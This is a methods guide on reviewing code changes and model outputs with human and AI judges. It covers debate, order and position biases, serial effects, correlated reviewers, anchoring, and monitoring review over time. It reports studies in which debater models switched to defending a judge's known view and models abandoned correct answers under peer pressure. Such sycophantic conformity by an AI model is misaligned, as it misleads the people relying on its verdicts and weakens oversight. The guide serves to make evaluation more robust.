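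Judges who correctly identified the side using the style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. But they identified the side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more inclined to call it biased, so this difference is weak evidence that training people to spot such styles would protect them. Judges were also poor at detecting the styles, reporting bias in 55% of the debates that contained one and in 49% of those that didn't.

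### Who speaks first

Liu and colleagues report a much larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers consider this estimate free of confounding because they balanced the order, but they did so across only four stories. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two. The table shows accuracy by story among the 242 judges whose explanations the researchers analysed.

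| Story | True side spoke | Judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% |

The order effect is the difference in accuracy between the first two stories and the last two, and it could just as well mean that the last two were harder. The true side spoke second in both of the last two stories, yet accuracy on them differed by 22 points, so differences between stories can be as large as the supposed effect of order.

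The reported p-value, below 0.001, treats the 369 judges as independent, but the order varied only from story to story. If order made no difference and the researchers had assigned it to the stories at random, the true side would still have spoken first in both of the easiest stories one time in six. The six language models used for screening showed the opposite pattern on the plain debates, with 5 of 12 verdicts correct when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second.

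To settle the question, researchers would need to show every story in both orders and randomly assign each judge to one order. They could then compare accuracy between the two orders within each story, so that the story's difficulty cancels out. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, they would need about 390 judges for each order, by the same calculation as for planted errors. They should spread those judges over dozens of stories, since an effect found in four stories might not occur in others.

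Swapping the order is easy only if neither side's text depends on the other's wording. In a sequential debate, the second speaker replies to what the first has written, so reversing the order would make the text incoherent. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's text for that round, so the software can display either one first. The Brown debates might have allowed a swap too, because the models replied to a fixed summary of the opposing claim instead of the opponent's words.

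Other experiments suggest that the direction of the effect depends on the format. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had a model judge sequential debates on moral and other contested questions. The judge favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of debaters. That speaker had the last word and had seen more of the opponent's case, so this preference wasn't purely an effect of position.

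*When Order Matters* (2026) reports that when models discuss a question and then vote, the first speaker has more influence over the final answer. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the first speaker shifted the attitudes of all three participants early on, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. Model judges that compare two finished answers are also affected by the order in which the answers appear. A team can't determine from these findings which order is fair for its own judges, so it should vary the order instead of choosing one.

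### Setting up a debate

The judge should not know which side the model favours. A team can ask the model for its own answer in a separate session, store it, and then start two new sessions, each assigned one position to argue. The labels should be neutral, since "the model's answer" and "the objection" would reveal which side the model favours. The model's preference can still influence the judge through the arguments themselves. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had favoured beforehand. This pushes the judge towards the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is right.

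The debaters shouldn't know the judge's view either. In the same study, models that knew the judge disagreed with them often chose to defend the judge's position instead of their own. They rarely changed position when they knew nothing about the judge.

As in commit-then-reveal, the judge should record an answer and a confidence level before reading the debate, so that the team can count how many wrong answers the debate corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. The team should check whether confidence predicts accuracy before relying on it. Carro and colleagues found in 2026 that judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but the most confident judges in the Brown study were right less than half the time.

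Half the judges of each debate, chosen at random, should see one side first, and the other half should see the other side first. If a team has only one judge per debate, it should randomise which side that judge sees first. Randomising stops an order effect from consistently favouring "safe" or "bug" and lets the team estimate the effect's size, but the order can still affect any single verdict.

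A team should not count a debate between copies of a model as an independent check on that model. If the model overlooks a bug, the copy arguing that the code has a bug may never mention it, so the judge sees two arguments that both omit it. Using a different model as the critic may reduce this risk.

Finally, the team should compare the judges' verdicts with the result of accepting all the model's answers. Suppose the model is right on 85 of 100 code changes, and judges who read a debate agree with it on 74 of those and correct 9 of its 15 errors. The judges are then right on 83 changes, two fewer than the model. They catch 9 errors that the team would otherwise have accepted, but they also wrongly reject 11 correct answers. If the errors are missed bugs in code that handles payments, catching them probably matters more than avoiding the wrong objections. To find out whether the debate itself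 helps, the team also needs a randomly chosen group of judges who see only the model's answer and its argument, because they might catch just as many errors.

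## Scoring and comparing many items in sequence

When a reviewer works through twenty code changes, each verdict can be affected by the change's place in the queue (a position effect) and by the change or verdict just before it (a serial effect).

### Which answer comes first

*DIAL* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Zheng and colleagues described position bias in model judges that compare two answers. In early tests, swapping the two answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, *Reliability without Validity*, 2026). The effect was strongest when the answers were close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

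Those rates are out of date. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured the effect of swapping the order of the answers for 16 of them. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, which uses human preferences as its reference, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two fifths.

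They also measured how much each judge favoured one position on MT-Bench. When every pair appears in both orders, a judge with no position bias would pick the first answer half the time. The gap from 50% was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Qwen was also the most likely to repeat its verdict when it saw the same prompt again, so a repeat test wouldn't have exposed this bias. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may affect these figures.

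A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split between first and second position on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) lists 908 comparisons of text summaries in which Haiku's preference depended on the order. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons and favored one position less strongly.

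Scoring answers one at a time doesn't remove order completely, because the scoring guide still lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests judges with a balanced set of orders, in which each score appears equally often in each position.

### Scoring a pair in both orders

To separate a judge's preference from the effect of order, a team can have it score each pair twice, once as A,B and once as B,A. Suppose a positive score means that the system listed first is better, and a negative score that the system listed second is better. If s(A,B) is the score with A listed first, then:

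Preference for A = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2

Order residual = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2

Suppose s(A,B) is +0.8 and s(B,A) is −0.2. The judge favours A both times, by 0.8 when A comes first and by 0.2 when it comes second. The preference for A is 0.5 and the residual is 0.3, so being listed first adds 0.3 in an item's favour. A judge unaffected by order would have given +0.5 and −0.5, with a residual of 0. In a single pair, some of the residual may be variation from run to run, so the team should average it over many pairs.

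Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran this test for *AgentLens*, a benchmark in which a model judge compares the full records of two coding agents' work on the same tasks. Their scores have the opposite sign, with positive numbers favouring the agent listed second, but the formulas still work. When the judge compared the end results of Claude Opus 4.7 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, it favoured Opus in both orders, scoring −0.39 with Opus first and +0.35 with Haiku first. The preference is 0.37 in size and the residual is −0.02, a slight lean towards the agent listed first. Across the five aspects of the work that the judge compared, no residual was larger than 0.03.

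Order may have mattered so little because the judge also received a separate review of each agent's work and was told to treat those reviews as its main evidence. A judge that sees only the raw work might be more affected by order. Order effects that point in opposite directions on different tasks could also cancel out in the averages, and Podivilov and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out position bias.

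They also had the judge compare two sets of records from the same model, GLM-5.1. On end results, the preference was 0.20, more than half the gap between Opus and Haiku, with a residual of only −0.01, so the judge consistently found one set better. A preference that persists after swapping therefore applies only to the two sets of work compared. To find out which system is better, the team also has to run the systems several times.

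### Acceptances after rejections

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 for serial effects. They put 30 research proposals in a single prompt, asked each model to accept or reject each one, and repeated this with 200 random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came just after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9).

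Some of the gap would appear even if the judge had no memory. Every batch contains the same 30 proposals, so once the judge has accepted a strong one, those that remain are slightly weaker on average. This can explain at most 3.4 points of the gap (1/29). But Gemini was more lenient in some batches than in others, which puts acceptances next to each other and hides part of the serial effect.

Li and Ding therefore fitted a model that accounts for both:

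Log-odds of acceptance = proposal's quality + β (if the judge accepted the previous proposal) + γ (if the proposal comes first) + batch's leniency

This is a Markov generalised linear mixed model, which means that each rating depends on the ones just before it (Markov) and that leniency varies randomly between batches (mixed). For Gemini, β was −0.53, so a proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have about a 58% chance after an acceptance in the same batch. For Claude, β was −1.06, which would lower the chance to 45%. The two ratings before the most recent one had smaller effects on Claude in the same direction. GPT-5.4-mini also became less likely to accept after an acceptance.

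Claude was much more likely to accept the first proposal it saw. In a simulation based on its fitted values, the first of six equally good proposals had a 91% chance of acceptance, the second 42% and the others 51% to 54%. The fitted models also predicted new data well, with 34 of 36 observed frequencies in 100 further batches falling within the 95% prediction intervals.

### Averages and balanced orders

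Teams often shuffle the items, run several batches and compare average acceptance rates. Li and Ding show that this works for finding the best item in a pool, given enough batches and a clear enough gap between the top two items. For comparing two groups, such as the outputs of two versions of a system, they recommend comparing the fitted model's quality estimates instead.

For example, ignoring order effects, suppose every output of version B has a quality of 1 in log-odds, so the judge accepts each one 73% of the time. Half of version A's outputs have a quality of 3 and half have −1. Their average quality is also 1, but the judge accepts the better half 95% of the time and the worse half 27%, or 61% overall. Version A looks 12 percentage points worse, however many batches the team runs. In the researchers' simulation of two equally good groups, a test based on acceptance rates found a false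 difference 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150, when the rate should have been 5%.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the team wants to know. If the team will use only the outputs the judge accepts, the acceptance rate is the right measure, and version A supplies fewer of those outputs. Order doesn't cause the discrepancy, so judging every item in a new session wouldn't remove it.

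The researchers tried both methods on an older comparison of two statistical techniques, in which people had preferred one technique's results. With Gemini as the judge, average acceptance rates significantly favoured the other technique, while the fitted model was inconclusive. With Claude, the averages were inconclusive and the fitted model's result matched the human preference. This check is limited because the human preference came from a paper Li co-wrote introducing the preferred technique.

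Li and Ding suggest replacing random orders with a Williams square when picking the best of a small pool by average rates. For four items, the orders are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each item appears once in each position and comes directly after every other item exactly once. The design needs an even number of items and at least as many batches as items, but it doesn't need more batches than shuffling. In simulations with six items, it raised the chance of picking the best by 1 to 3 percentage points for a judge like Claude and made no detectable difference for one like Gemini. It brought no clear benefit when combined with the fitted model. They generally recommend shuffling at random and fitting the model.

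### The other items in the prompt

Shuffling evens out the effects over many batches, but most teams judge each item only once. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how much a single verdict depends on the batch. Five small open models judged whether 2,000 online comments were harmful and graded 2,000 short student answers, 25 to a prompt. When the researchers put the same items into new random batches, 11% to 22% of the decisions changed. Relabelling the items or rewording the instructions changed at most 8%. Larger open models changed 6% to 15% of their decisions in new batches. On an easier task, telling good business reviews from bad ones by star rating, the small models changed only 3% to 4%.

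Overall accuracy barely changed because new errors replaced old ones. A team that checks only accuracy would therefore miss that an item's verdict depends partly on its batch.

Both the other items and the judge's verdicts on them influence its next decision. Xie and Alanwar interrupted models partway through an answer and swapped in the verdicts from another batch, which changed 7% to 23% of the next decisions. Swapping in the other batch's texts instead changed 9% to 26%. Hiding a model's earlier verdicts would therefore leave much of the influence.

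Shorter batches may not help much. *AMEL* (2026) gave models histories of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements, 90% of them the same, and reports that the effect on the next judgement did not keep growing as the histories got longer.

Voting also takes much more computation, and it only partly solves the problem. When Xie and Alanwar ran each batch in nine orders and took the majority verdict, 52% to 60% of the changes between batches remained. Reordering can't remove the influence of the other items in the prompt. Even the majority over fifteen different batches disagreed with the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases, so batching shifts some verdicts consistently. But batching can also improve judgments. Three of the four larger models were clearly better at ranking comments by harm when they saw them in batches.

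### A wrong reading of a whole review

A model can also carry over an interpretation from one item to the next. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a meta-reviewer to judge whether individual criticisms of scientific papers were correct, and it handled all the criticisms of a paper in one conversation. One paper was about a silicon light source, but some of the criticisms in its file seemed to concern a different paper, on biosensors. The meta-reviewer concluded that the human reviewer had read the wrong paper and dismissed that reviewer's later criticisms in almost the same words. Some of these were about the light source, including how it shed heat and how much current it could take, and human experts had rated them correct.

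This error is the opposite of the one in the proposal study, where an acceptance made another acceptance less likely. Here, one dismissal led to more dismissals. Randomizing the order wouldn't reliably prevent this, because a misleading criticism could still come early.

Kim and colleagues found the case by reading through the model's disagreements with experts, and they don't report judging the same criticisms in separate conversations. Carry-over is still a convincing explanation, given the repeated wording and the plainly relevant criticisms. Another of their examples, in which the model overrated three similar complaints about one paper, is weaker because the model might have made the same mistake three times independently. Kim and colleagues suggest judging each item separately or telling the model to start afresh before each one.

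### People who rate in sequence

Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, looked for serial effects in 26,174 decisions by 117 people who reviewed applicants to a US graduate programme. They argue that a borderline applicant looks better after a run of weak ones and is more likely to get in. Their evidence is that reviewers' decisions fitted a statistical classifier's predictions less clearly the longer it had been since the reviewer last accepted someone.

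Their main measure of bias shows the opposite pattern. Reviewers were less likely to accept an applicant the longer it had been since their last acceptance, with a correlation of −0.25. This doesn't show that one decision affected the next, because strict reviewers have long gaps between acceptances and a low chance of accepting anyone. Pooling them with lenient reviewers would produce a negative correlation even if no decision affected the next. Reviewers also chose the order in which they read the files. The batches in the proposal study are better evidence because the researchers randomised them.

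The paper also includes an experiment in which 90 online workers read product reviews and decided whether the products interested them. Compared with a random order, alternating strong and weak reviews raised agreement with the original star ratings by 3%, and an order chosen by a trained model raised it by 7%. This is some evidence that order affects people, but star ratings are an imperfect standard here, because someone can reasonably have no interest in a book that another reader gave five stars. An order based on predicted quality can also reveal the predictions. For example, an engineer who notices that good and bad code changes alternate can guess what the model predicted for the next one.

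Echterhoff and colleagues also tried correcting decisions afterwards by using the classifier when a reviewer seemed anchored. Agreement with the final admissions decisions rose by about 2%. But the classifier had been trained on the same kind of decisions and predicted them with 98% accuracy, so using it more often would probably have raised agreement even if no reviewer was anchored.

### Choosing a procedure

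| Procedure | Extra cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context per item | Instructions repeated for every item | No common standard from seeing the items together |
| Random order | Almost none | Effects on individual verdicts |
| Swapped duplicates | Twice as many comparisons | Close pairs with no clear winner |
| Statistical correction | Many batches and someone to fit the model | Errors if the model fits badly |

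For accepting or rejecting code changes with a model, a fresh context for each change is usually the best choice. Xie and Alanwar recommend it for ambiguous items, together with a cached prefix, which lets the provider reuse its processing of the shared instructions. If the instructions take 2,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and each of 25 changes takes 400, one batch needs 12,000 tokens of input and 25 separate prompts need 60,000. If reused instructions cost a tenth of the normal price, the separate prompts cost the same as 16,800 full-price tokens, which is 40% more than the batch but far less than voting over nine orders.

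When a judge chooses between two versions of a change, the team should run the comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the verdict changes with the order, the team should record a tie or ask a person, because the judge has no stable preference and the swap doesn't show which version is better.

Statistical correction is more useful for benchmarks, where a team compares systems over many items. *DIAL* describes paired-comparison models in which the chance that A beats B depends on the difference in their quality and on which is listed first. The team can use such a model to estimate the order effect across all the pairs without running every pair twice, as long as both orders occur often enough in the data.

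An engineer can't forget earlier reviews before starting the next one. The easiest precaution is to give each engineer the queue in a different random order, so that a given change doesn't always follow the same one. The team can also ask a colleague who hasn't seen the first verdict to review borderline changes again if they came after a long run of approvals or rejections.

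## Combining verdicts and keeping them independent over time

Once an engineer and a model have both judged a code change, the team has to combine their verdicts into one decision. The second verdict adds less the more often both reviewers make the same mistake.

### What correlated reviewers are worth

Suppose *n* equally noisy reviewers score the same items, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. If *r* were zero, averaging their scores would divide the variance of the error by *n*. With correlated errors, averaging divides it only by

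Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

so the panel removes as much noise as that many independent reviewers would. Three reviewers count as 2.1 at *r* = 0.2 and as 1.4 at *r* = 0.6. Adding people or models helps less and less, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

The formula assumes that all reviewers are equally noisy and all pairs of reviewers equally correlated, and it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), model judges picked the better answer in each of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93% of the time. Five small open models, each run with two prompts, counted as 3.75 independent judges, but their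 majority was right only 60% of the time (with ties counted as wrong). The first panel is the better choice for a team that wants good verdicts, but unanimity among its three judges shouldn't be treated as three separate confirmations.

Treating every judge's vote as a separate observation can also distort comparisons between systems. On one type of question, a test that did this found a significant difference in 28% of simulated comparisons where a test that counted each item once did not.

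### Shared mistakes without contact

Although none of these judges saw another's verdict, the three frontier models all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one.

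*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found much the same with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between this panel and an independent one.

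Some of those shared errors may have been reasonable minority readings. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. That can't explain Hossain and colleagues' result, because they used different data.

A model may be a more independent second reviewer than a colleague, although people and models also share mistakes, as the lung pathology trial showed. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts in six datasets on skin cancer, fake videos, forecasting and criminal rearrest. In five, two people agreed with each other more than a person agreed with the machine, after correction for chance.

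### A thousand outputs

In a hypothetical example, a team reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. The human reviewer catches 70% of the faulty outputs and the model catches 80%. Each wrongly flags 10% of the sound outputs, and their errors are independent.

| | Both flag | Only the human | Only the model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 |
| 900 sound | 9 | 81 | 81 | 729 |

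In a blind review, at least one of the two reviewers flags 94 of the faults. They disagree on 200 outputs, which go to a third party for arbitration. An arbiter who made no mistakes would catch all 94 faults and leave only 9 false alarms.

Now suppose the human sees the model's verdict first, accepts all its flags and catches only 40% of the faults the model missed. Together they catch 88 faults (80 + 8). They also produce at least 90 false alarms, which no arbiter looks at because the two reviewers agree.

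With the review times assumed earlier (20 minutes without the model's verdict, 12 with it and 20 for each arbitration), the blind process takes 400 hours and the other takes 200. The blind process therefore takes about 33 extra hours for each of the six additional faults it finds. But it also removes at least 81 false alarms. If each false alarm would have caused an hour of needless rework, the net extra time falls to about 20 hours per fault.

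Whether the team gets those six faults depends on the arbiter, who has to recognise 38 faults that one reviewer missed. If the arbiter catches 70% of them, the total is about 83, fewer than the anchored pair catches. A team that mainly fears missed faults could skip the arbiter and reject anything that either reviewer flags, which catches 94 faults but raises 171 false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports a similar trade-off in real screening, where a blinded second radiologist found 82 more cancers across 99,013 mammograms and raised 530 more false alarms.

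The gain also depends on the two reviewers missing faults independently. If their misses had a correlation of 0.2, they would miss about 10 of the same faults instead of 6, and blind review could catch at most 90. At a correlation of about 0.33, blind review would have no advantage over the 88.

### Settling a disagreement

Averaging keeps the verdicts independent because no reviewer sees another's. It works for scores, but two yes-or-no verdicts that disagree tie. It can also hide a problem that only one reviewer found. If one reviewer rates a change's risk at 1 out of 5 and the other, who has found a bug, rates it at 5, the average is 3, the same as if both had chosen 3. The team should look at large gaps before averaging the scores.

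A third blind reviewer keeps the verdicts independent and produces a decision. Berger and colleagues studied a version in which a person and a machine judge separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If people are right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and errors are independent, then:

Accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

People needed per item = 2 − hm − (1 − h)(1 − m)

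If people are right 70% of the time and a machine is right 85% of the time, the mixed procedure is right 84.7% of the time and needs an average of 1.36 people per item. A majority vote of three such people, with the third consulted only to break a tie, is right 78.4% of the time and needs an average of 2.42. Across the six datasets, Berger and colleagues found that the mixed procedure was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The machine alone was more accurate than the mixed procedure in all six. The procedure therefore suits a team that needs a person to approve every decision, but it doesn't necessarily improve on the machine's accuracy.

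Arbiters often see the earlier verdicts, and they can reject correct flags that the model added. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with an AI in records from 45,602 women, and had pairs of readers arbitrate. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 65% of cancers, counting those found up to 39 months later. Arbitration cut this to 49%, barely above the 48% for two human readers with arbitration. It also raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 88% to 97%.

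The arbiters overruled 93 correct flags from the AI. They had reason to doubt some of these flags, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded location. In 24, however, it had marked only the cancer. Even a blind arbiter might have missed many of these cancers, since the original screening had not found 80 of the 93.

As in the breast-screening calculation described earlier, Warren and colleagues report more arbitrations but less reading time overall. Arbitrations rose by 53%, and reading time fell by 40% when each arbitration was counted in the same way. The saving also depends on the number of arbiters. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the calculated saving in human reads was 31% with one arbiter and 19% with three.

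Arbitration only helps when reviewers disagree, and a second reviewer who sees the first verdict may disagree less often. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the mammograms of 1.1 million women, each read by two people. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests, the second disagreed 39% of the time if blind to that verdict and 33% if not. Unblinded readers therefore let some doubtful recalls bypass arbitration. Centres chose whether to blind their readers, so other differences between centres may explain part of the gap.

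Discussion lets one reviewer show the other a line of code they overlooked, which neither averaging nor voting can do. But the verdicts after a discussion are no longer independent, and agreement may mean only that one reviewer deferred to the other. The team should record both verdicts before the discussion starts. If the reviewers still disagree afterward, the team should send their evidence, without their conclusions, to a third person.

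### When models see each other's answers

Models often give way when they review each other's answers. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had groups of two or three models exchange answers over several rounds. On questions where the models disagreed at first and at least one was right, pairs failed to end with everyone on the right answer 55% to 86% of the time, and groups of three failed 27% to 52% of the time. These rates include groups that still disagreed at the end, so not every failure means that a model gave way. Groups of three were also more accurate than a single model on the harder test, although some of that gain may come from starting with three answers rather than from the exchange.

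In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested how a shared message affects a vote. Six open models judged whether texts were unsafe, first alone and then after seeing the opinions of six invented peers. One text was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe when they judged it alone, but unsafe after seeing the peers call it unsafe.

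| What the models saw | Average false-alarm rate | Majority's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 36% | 22% |
| Six peers who abstained | 57% | 43% |
| Six peers who wrongly chose "unsafe" | 88% | 100% |

Voting helps only while most reviewers are right, and it made the result worse once the message had caused most of them to err. The majority's error rate in the last row is what independent voters with such high individual error rates would produce, so a team that measured only the correlation between the models' errors could miss the problem. Hu and Qu recommend testing each reviewer alone and with the context it will receive in use.

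The models in that panel were small and old, and newer ones vary in how often they change their verdicts. GPT-5.4 mini changed 12% to 58% of its correct "safe" verdicts, depending on the dataset. In *Jagged Judges*, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts after a single challenge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested conformed, mostly to answers close to the model's own, and that ten peers often had no more influence than five.

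*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that repeating one assertion can influence a model as much as a real majority does. If a summary, a label and a comment all repeat the same tool's verdict, the next model may treat them as three opinions. Its confidence won't reveal the mistake, because models that abandoned a right answer gave the new wrong one an average probability of 0.92.

Telling models to resist peer pressure can also make them reject valid corrections. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models against four invented peers who all gave the same answer. When the peers were wrong, the models gave up 23% of their correct answers on general knowledge and 71% on obscure facts. The strongest published remedy, a prompt called Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 percentage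 points more of their correct general-knowledge answers. But when the peers were right and the model was wrong, models given this prompt accepted the correction 15.3 percentage points less often.

Reasoning before answering improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on subjects where the models could work out the answer themselves. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) also found that reasoning first cut conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7%. Promising a reward for correctness, however, did not reduce the number of right answers that models abandoned during a debate in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025).

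Running each model in a separate session avoids the trade-off, because each gives its verdict without seeing the others' and the software counts the votes. If the team wants the models to correct each other afterwards, it can use commit-then-reveal, in which each model records its verdict before seeing the others'.

### Labels that return to the model

Anchoring can build up over time if a team uses its reviewers' corrections to improve the model. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common loop in which a model judge scores an output, a person corrects the score, and the corrections become examples in the judge's prompt. If the person mostly accepted the judge's scores, the judge learns from its own scores. Dietz and colleagues call uncritical acceptance of a model's labels the rubber-stamp effect.

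Suppose a model labels 100 code changes and gets 20 wrong. Engineers see its labels and correct 8 of the errors. The finished set contains 12 errors, all from the model. The model scores 92% against this set, although its true accuracy is 80%. A model that labels every change correctly would score only 88%, so the team would reject it.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect with 410 online workers, who labelled the themes in quotes from conversations about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded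 it against the assisted labels instead of the unassisted ones.

Improvement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the task was subjective and the suggestions may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked. Llama's score also rose to 0.79 when workers saw its suggestions instead, while the two models' own labels matched each other at only 0.62. Each group's labels had moved closer to those of the model it saw than the two models' labels were to each other, so the groups can't both have been moving towards the same correct labels.

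The workers felt more confident with suggestions but were no faster. All five also agreed with a suggested label more often, so a team that uses agreement between annotators as a sign of quality would have thought the assisted labels were better. The content of the labels also changed, with the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data appearing in 4 quotes without suggestions and 19 with them.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't make the verdicts fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same error. They also underrate more accurate models.

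People should therefore label the test set before seeing any model's labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators make their first judgements unaided, and an expert then reviews the cases where the model disagrees with them. This corrects oversights by either the annotators or the model but misses the mistakes they share, so the expert should also check a sample of the cases where they agree. For training labels, where unaided labelling may cost too much, the team should at least record which labels began as a model's draft and keep those out of the test set.

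### Checks for everyday use

A review process that works at launch can slowly turn into a formality. The team needs an ongoing comparison to detect this. The simplest is to hide the model's verdict on a fixed, randomly chosen share of items, say 5%, and compare how often engineers disagree with the model on those items and on the rest.

In the example with 1,000 outputs, blind reviewers disagree on 20%. If the anchored human still wrongly flags 10% of the sound outputs that the model passed, the human and the model disagree on about 9%. Detecting a gap that large takes about 150 blind and 150 non-blind items. A team that reviews 1,000 items a month would need three months to collect that many blind ones. Detecting a gap as small as the one Cooper and colleagues found would take more than 1,100 of each. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that UK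 screening software lets second readers unblind themselves, so a log should record each time someone does.

The team should also plant errors at roughly the model's real error rate, because too many can change how people review. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half of the 758 examinations showed cancer. Radiologists in the study flagged 59% of the 758, while the original screening had flagged 34%. If the team plants errors in live work, it must also correct them before any code is merged.

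As well as first verdicts, the log should include every model warning that a reviewer saw and rejected. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists saw 2,233 AI warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The 48% acceptance rate shows that they weren't approving every warning, but to judge the rejections, the programme would also need to follow up the women whose warnings were rejected.

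Most warning signs have an innocent explanation, which the team can check:

| Pattern in the log | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers disagree with the model less each month | The model has improved | Has disagreement fallen on blind items too? |
| Reviews take less time | Changes are smaller or engineers more practised | Do engineers still catch planted errors? |
| Nearly every first verdict is "safe" | Bugs are rare | Do first verdicts catch known bugs? |
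| Engineers nearly always switch when the model disagrees | The model is more accurate | How often do they switch when it is wrong? |

If engineers disagree with the model much less when they can see its verdict, the team should count an engineer's approval and the model's as one review. For the changes that could do the most damage, engineers should then record their verdicts before seeing the model's and compare the two, even if that means the team reviews fewer of the other changes.
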